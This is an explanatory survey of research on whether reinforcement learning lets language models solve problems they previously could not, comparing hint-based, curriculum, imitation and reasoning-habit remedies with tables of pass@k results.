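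OpenAI used a general reasoning model, without a separate system to search through proof strategies. The model found a result that no person had written down, but the result wasn't necessarily rare among the model's own outputs. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, OpenAI's chart shows that the model solved the problem about half the time with the largest token budget. GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could also solve it with a small hint.

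The proof applied known tools from algebraic number theory to a geometric question. This resembles the synthetic tasks in which a model learned new combinations of familiar skills, except that here nobody controlled what the model had already learned.

Repeated attempts at other open problems show how much success rates can vary. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 open conjectures and required proofs or disproofs in Lean. With one attempt each and a limit of $300, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, while four other models resolved none. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, brought its total to five:

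| Erdős problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 |

The model solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which puts its success rate above about 61% at 95% confidence. A particular model can therefore be likely to solve a problem that people failed to solve for decades. The six solutions appear to contain three distinct arguments, so the model wasn't just repeating one lucky idea. The 172 failures are harder to interpret for any single conjecture, because each conjecture had only two to five attempts.

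These are success rates for a trained model that could test its work in Lean for hours. In earlier tests of similar agents on other conjectures, adding helper agents and a library of papers did not change accuracy. But Adamczewski and Bloom didn't test GPT-6 Astra without Lean's feedback, and neither they nor OpenAI report success rates for the pretrained models behind these systems. The proofs therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning created the ability to find them or made an existing ability more reliable.

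## Hints, demonstrations and further training that supply missing solutions

Search can assemble a solution from steps that a model can already write. If the model almost never writes one of the steps, that step has to come from somewhere else, such as the opening of a known solution, a full solution to imitate, or examples of a better way of working. Training with this help raises a new problem, because the model will later have to work without it.

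### More exploration without new information

*POPE* starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that has already been through post-training. Given 32 attempts per problem, the model solved fewer than half of a popular set of about 17,000 competition problems. The researchers then collected 256 harder problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. They allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt so that the model wouldn't fail because it ran out of space.

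The model could occasionally solve even these problems. In a fresh set of samples, 0.57% of attempts succeeded on average, and a problem with that success rate would fail 128 times in a row about half the time. GRPO on these problems alone, without any help, raised accuracy on them to 13.6%, which is the baseline a remedy has to beat.

The researchers first tried to make the model explore more without telling it anything about the solutions. They added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. The model's uncertainty grew out of control, and it solved about as many hard problems as it did without the bonus.

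They also loosened GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, so that a rare success could have more effect. The model's uncertainty rose sharply again, but it solved no more problems. Their explanation is that one update can't make a long, unlikely solution likely. The update mostly boosts words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which almost anything can follow, and weakens the model's confidence in its usual choices, so later attempts become more random.

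Training directly for pass@k did worse than ordinary training, and the gap widened as k increased. To encourage variety, this objective gives wrong attempts some credit when another attempt in their group succeeds. If one attempt in a group of eight is correct, each wrong one gets 43% as much credit as the correct one when k is 4. When k is 8, each gets the same credit as the correct one, so training no longer favors the correct attempt. If all eight fail, none of them gets credit.

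### Interference from easier problems

Easier problems supplied the first rewards in several earlier experiments, such as the path-finding task, but in *POPE* they lowered accuracy on the hard problems. Final accuracy on those problems was 13.6% without easier problems, 8.2% with 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time, and 2.2% with about 1,000 easy problems.

They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to improve fastest where it already earns rewards. With groups of eight samples, a problem with a 30% success rate gives a gradient 94% of the time, while one with a 0.5% success rate gives a gradient 4% of the time. Both problems change the same weights, so most updates come from the easy one, and some of them can make correct solutions to the hard one even rarer.

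A smaller experiment used one hard problem and one easy one. When the easy problem was on an unrelated subject, the model learned the hard problem much more slowly than when it trained on the hard problem alone. An easy problem on a similar subject, with a similar success rate, slowed learning much less.

Interference slows learning on hard problems but doesn't necessarily stop it. The mixed runs still ended above the base model's 0.57%, and Zhu and Han's model learned to solve some hard problems by training mostly on other problems. Mixing may also have left fewer attempts for the hard problems, which would explain part of the drop.

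### Starting from part of a known solution

POPE stands for "privileged on-policy exploration". It uses known solutions, usually written by people, in three steps:

1. Cut the solution to each hard problem at several evenly spaced points, and find the shortest opening from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
2. Add this opening to the problem, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.
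3. Run GRPO on an equal mixture of the hinted problems and the original ones.

For each problem, the model receives the opening of one correct solution from an outside source. GRPO trains only on what the model writes after that opening, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the opening itself. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), giving a small vision-language model the first half of a solution raised its success rate from 7.2% to 34.4%.

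Practice with a hint can help a model solve a problem without one. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each right 1% of the time. Without a hint, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and 0.08% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If a hint supplies the first half, 7.7% of groups contain a success, so the model can learn the second half. Once it gets that half right 50% of the time, its success rate without the hint is 0.5%, and 3.9% of unhinted groups contain a success. Ordinary training can then teach the model the first half.

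This only works if the model can reach the same point by itself. The researchers think a habit of going back over earlier steps helps, because a model that restates and re-examines the opening works through steps it might also reach without it. To test this, they told the model to continue from the opening without repeating or paraphrasing any of it. The model then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them.

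The table gives unhinted results on the 256 hard problems.

| Training problems | pass@1, no hints in training | pass@1, hints in training | pass@16, no hints in training | pass@16, hints in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 36.4% |

When the model trained only on hard problems, hints raised pass@1 slightly and pass@16 by almost 10 points. They raised pass@1 most when the training mixture contained many easy problems, because they counteracted interference.

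These are training problems, so some of the gain could come from remembering the hints. New problems test general ability better. With about 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, hints raised pass@1 on HMMT 2025, a hard student competition, from 37.0% to 40.5% and pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4%. On AIME 2025, which is easier, hints made almost no difference.

### Learning to depend on the hint

Training on hinted attempts rewards a model for succeeding with help, but the finished model has to succeed without it. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that can choose between a shortcut that always works with the hint and never without it, and a sound method that works 30% of the time either way. Training on hinted attempts favours the shortcut, so the model then fails every time without the hint. *Teach to Learn* (2026) also found that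 updates from hinted attempts can favour solving with hints over solving the original problem.

Agrawal and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each token's advantage by

P(token, given the problem) / P(token, given the problem and the hint)

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens the model has already written. A token the model would have written without the hint keeps full credit, while one it wrote only because of the hint gets little.

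If this weight applied to whole solutions, the average update from rewards would match the one from unhinted attempts. Correct hinted solutions to the hardest problems would then count for very little. If the success rate is p without the hint and q with it, the average weight is p/q for correct solutions and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for wrong ones. When p is 0.001 and q is 0.5, correct solutions keep 0.2% of their credit on average and wrong ones count about double. If p were zero, the model would learn nothing from its hinted successes.

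Weighting each token separately reduces this problem. Suppose 10 tokens in a 1,000-token solution are ten times less likely without the hint, and the hint doesn't affect the rest. The weight for the whole solution is 1 in 10 billion, but the average weight per token is 0.991. Successful solutions can therefore keep most of their credit in practice, although the proof covers only whole-solution weights.

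Each hint was the opening of a solution, in one of five lengths from 20% of the solution to all of it. On one set of hard MATH problems, the average reward rose from 0.091 without a hint to 0.790 with the complete solution. The second figure mostly measures the ability to restate a solution, and the model still failed about a fifth of the time. The training set was harder, with 595 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. When it tried them again later, it succeeded in 0.7% of attempts.

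The next table compares methods that Agrawal and colleagues ran themselves. The last two columns are averages over three other sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Hard training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 26.8% | 49.0% |
| GRPO | 1.0% | 27.8% | 49.6% |
| POPE | 6.8% | 30.3% | 51.4% |
| Off-Context GRPO | 6.2% | 31.7% | 51.4% |

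Both hinted methods clearly beat GRPO on the hard problems. The correction added 1.4 points to pass@1 on new problems and nothing to pass@16, so it made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. About two thirds of the pass@1 gain came from one benchmark, Gaokao2023, where results varied by about two points between runs.

Each experiment on the smaller models was run only once. With 3 billion parameters, POPE raised accuracy on the hard training problems to 6.1%, but the corrected method reached only 1.3%, barely above GRPO's 1.0%, as the p/q weight would lead us to expect. On new problems, the corrected method was still ahead, by 25.2% to 24.0%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that small models can't cope with the mismatch, since two other hinted methods fell below GRPO, although their version of POPE stayed slightly above it.

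Hints can also speed up learning while narrowing what the model learns. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, trained a model on 64 programming problems with GRPO, adding either pseudocode or the key idea to each problem. With hints, the model took 60 to 70 steps to solve about 60% of the training problems, compared with 170 without them. At that point, the models trained with hints did about as well as the one trained without them on rewritten versions of the same problems, but worse on different problems. These hints described a solution, so hints that provide the first part of one may not have the same drawback.

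### Openings written by weaker models

The opening of a solution can be useful even if it is wrong. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had much smaller models start solutions for Qwen2.5-7B to finish. They used these openings for a fifth of the training prompts and cut off each opening just before the point where Qwen's uncertainty about the text dropped most sharply.

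| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| GRPO | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| GRPO with openings by Gemma-2-2B | 39.0% | 70.7% |

Another language model judged 200 openings from each small model and found that most gave no real guidance or pointed in the wrong direction. Qwen2.5-7B's own openings were better, but training with them gave a lower pass@128 (68.8%). Shen and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar openings help by moving the model away from its usual reasoning, whether or not they contain a good idea.

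The method therefore adds variety but does not supply missing solutions. It recovered about two thirds of the coverage GRPO lost, but the model still solved fewer problems within 128 attempts than before training. The result also depends on the settings. When half of the prompts had openings, pass@128 was 67.9%, almost the same as with GRPO alone.

### Curricula with a few worked solutions

A curriculum decides which problems a model practises and when. It adds no solutions by itself, so Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined one with a small number of solutions from a teacher model. They repeated these steps three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

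1. Draw 256 samples per training problem to find out which problems the model solves easily, rarely or never.
2. Fine-tune the model on the teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 problems, some that it rarely solves and some that it never solves.
3. Run GRPO on a range of difficulties that includes the unsolved problems, usually with enough solvable ones to earn rewards.

Training with a curriculum and a teacher raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, while GRPO without either lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues count 226 problems that a starting model never solved but its trained version did. Their totals imply that the starting models solved 38 problems that their trained versions did not. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning produced more losses than gains.

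The count of 226 may be too high. It relies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct having 86 unsolved problems before training, but that model's coverage figures imply 53. The other four models still gained 173 problems and lost 33.

The low starting scores are a bigger concern. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solved 3.3% of AIME 2025 problems in one attempt and 10% in 256 attempts. In *POPE*, the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 48% in one attempt. If a tight token limit cut off many solutions, some of the gain may come from learning to finish within it, as in Yang's comparison. Lucky guesses could also contribute to the gain on AIME.

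Cai and colleagues didn't test the teacher's solutions without the curriculum, so it is unclear which mattered more. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO reached higher coverage than the full method on two of the three benchmarks. The results are good evidence that a little outside help can expand coverage at large k, but weak evidence that the curriculum does.

### What imitation adds, and how far it carries

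A reward can strengthen a solution only after the model has written it. Imitation doesn't have this limit, because it raises the probability of every token in a given solution, even one the model would write once in a trillion attempts. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on worked solutions widened coverage, while reinforcement learning mostly narrowed it. Ran and colleagues found that even one worked example could be enough for reinforcement learning to continue from there.

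The model may memorise solutions without learning when to use the ideas in them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the 64 programming problems, either by imitating reference solutions or by GRPO without hints. They compared the models when each solved about 60% of the training problems.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training problems, in Python | 26% | 61% | 60% |
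| The same problems, in C++ | 24% | 41% | 54% |
| The same tasks with a new story | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| Other problems needing the same kind of algorithm | 24% | 19% | 33% |
| Unrelated programming problems | 22% | 22% | 35% |

Imitation helped with the same problems in another programming language, but hardly at all when those problems were given a new story. With 256 training problems instead of 64, GRPO kept its lead on the C++ and new-story tests, but the two methods did about equally well on problems that differed from the training ones. Some of imitation's weakness may therefore come from training on only 64 problems.

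Imitation also transferred better when the solutions resembled the model's own writing. The model's own correct samples, with a perplexity of 1.30 under the model, transferred best, followed by the reference solutions (2.51) and solutions by another model, GPT-OSS-20B (4.29). The model's own solutions are therefore the best material to imitate, but there are none for hard problems that it never solves.

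Fine-tuning on human-written solutions did more damage in *POPE*, where it cut Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. The fine-tuned model reached only 2.0% accuracy on the hard training problems, compared with 13.6% for the model trained with GRPO. Fine-tuning on the openings of the human-written solutions, followed by the model's own correct continuations, gave 5.1%. Reinforcement learning from this second fine-tuned model solved hardly any more hard problems than reinforcement learning from the original model.

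A copy of the model that can see the demonstration can also guide the model token by token, which worked well on Ran and colleagues' physics formulas. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that a similar method beat ordinary imitation on rewritten versions of the training problems, but made the model worse on different problems than it had been before training. The high accuracy on physics formulas may therefore not extend far beyond the problem templates used in training.

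These results don't rule out large-scale distillation, which uses many more problems and raised coverage in Yue and colleagues' tests. But distillation requires a teacher that can already solve the problems, so it can't account for further gains in the best available model.

### Habits that help a model learn

Outside examples can also teach a model how to work through a problem. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the pretrained models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. Both models started with low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

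Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results, backtracked from failed approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

Llama did just as well after learning from examples that used the habits but ended in wrong answers, so the gain didn't depend on correct answers. Extra length didn't explain it either, because Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% after learning from examples filled with placeholder text.

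Backtracking can help because it fits several attempts into one sample. If each approach works 5% of the time, a model that notices its failures and tries up to 20 independent approaches in one sample succeeds 64% of the time. Reinforcement learning then has many more successes to reward, even though the model is no better at any single approach.

Mid-training can teach a model these habits before reinforcement learning starts. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text filtered to emphasise the four behaviours, and Llama then improved as much as Qwen. Mid-training can also add knowledge of a new setting. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's model needed a small amount of such exposure before reinforcement learning could build on it.

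The evidence on habits comes from two small models and one puzzle, Countdown, where checking is unusually valuable because simple arithmetic shows whether an answer is right. Llama was already solving some puzzles without the extra examples, so the experiment shows that habits can speed up learning, but not that they make an unsolvable problem solvable.

### Comparing the remedies

The gains below come from different models, problems and sample sizes, so their sizes aren't comparable.

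| Remedy | Source | Outside information | Measured gain | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings of correct solutions | *POPE* | Part of a solution to each hard problem | pass@16 on hard training problems: 42.5%, against 32.9% for GRPO | The model may come to depend on the hint |
| Openings with a correction | Agrawal and colleagues | The same | pass@1 on new problems: 31.7%, against 27.8% for GRPO | Can remove credit for successes on the hardest problems |
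| Openings by weaker models | Shen and colleagues | Partial attempts, mostly unhelpful | pass@128: 70.7%, against 67.8% for GRPO | Coverage stays below the base model's |
| Curriculum with a teacher | Cai and colleagues | 20 to 43 solutions per round | pass@256: 9.8 points above the starting models | Unclear whether the teacher or the curriculum helped |
| Imitation of full solutions | Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | A solution to every training problem | Accuracy on training problems: from 26% to 61% | Little transfer to different problems |
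| Examples of reasoning habits | Gandhi and colleagues | Worked attempts, which can be wrong | Llama matches Qwen's 60%, up from about 30% | Evidence from one puzzle |

Full demonstrations and openings of correct solutions require someone to have solved the problem already. If no one has, a developer can use them only on related problems and hope that the skill transfers. *POPE* also expects openings not to be enough when a model lacks the knowledge to continue from them, in which case the model may have to learn from the solution directly.
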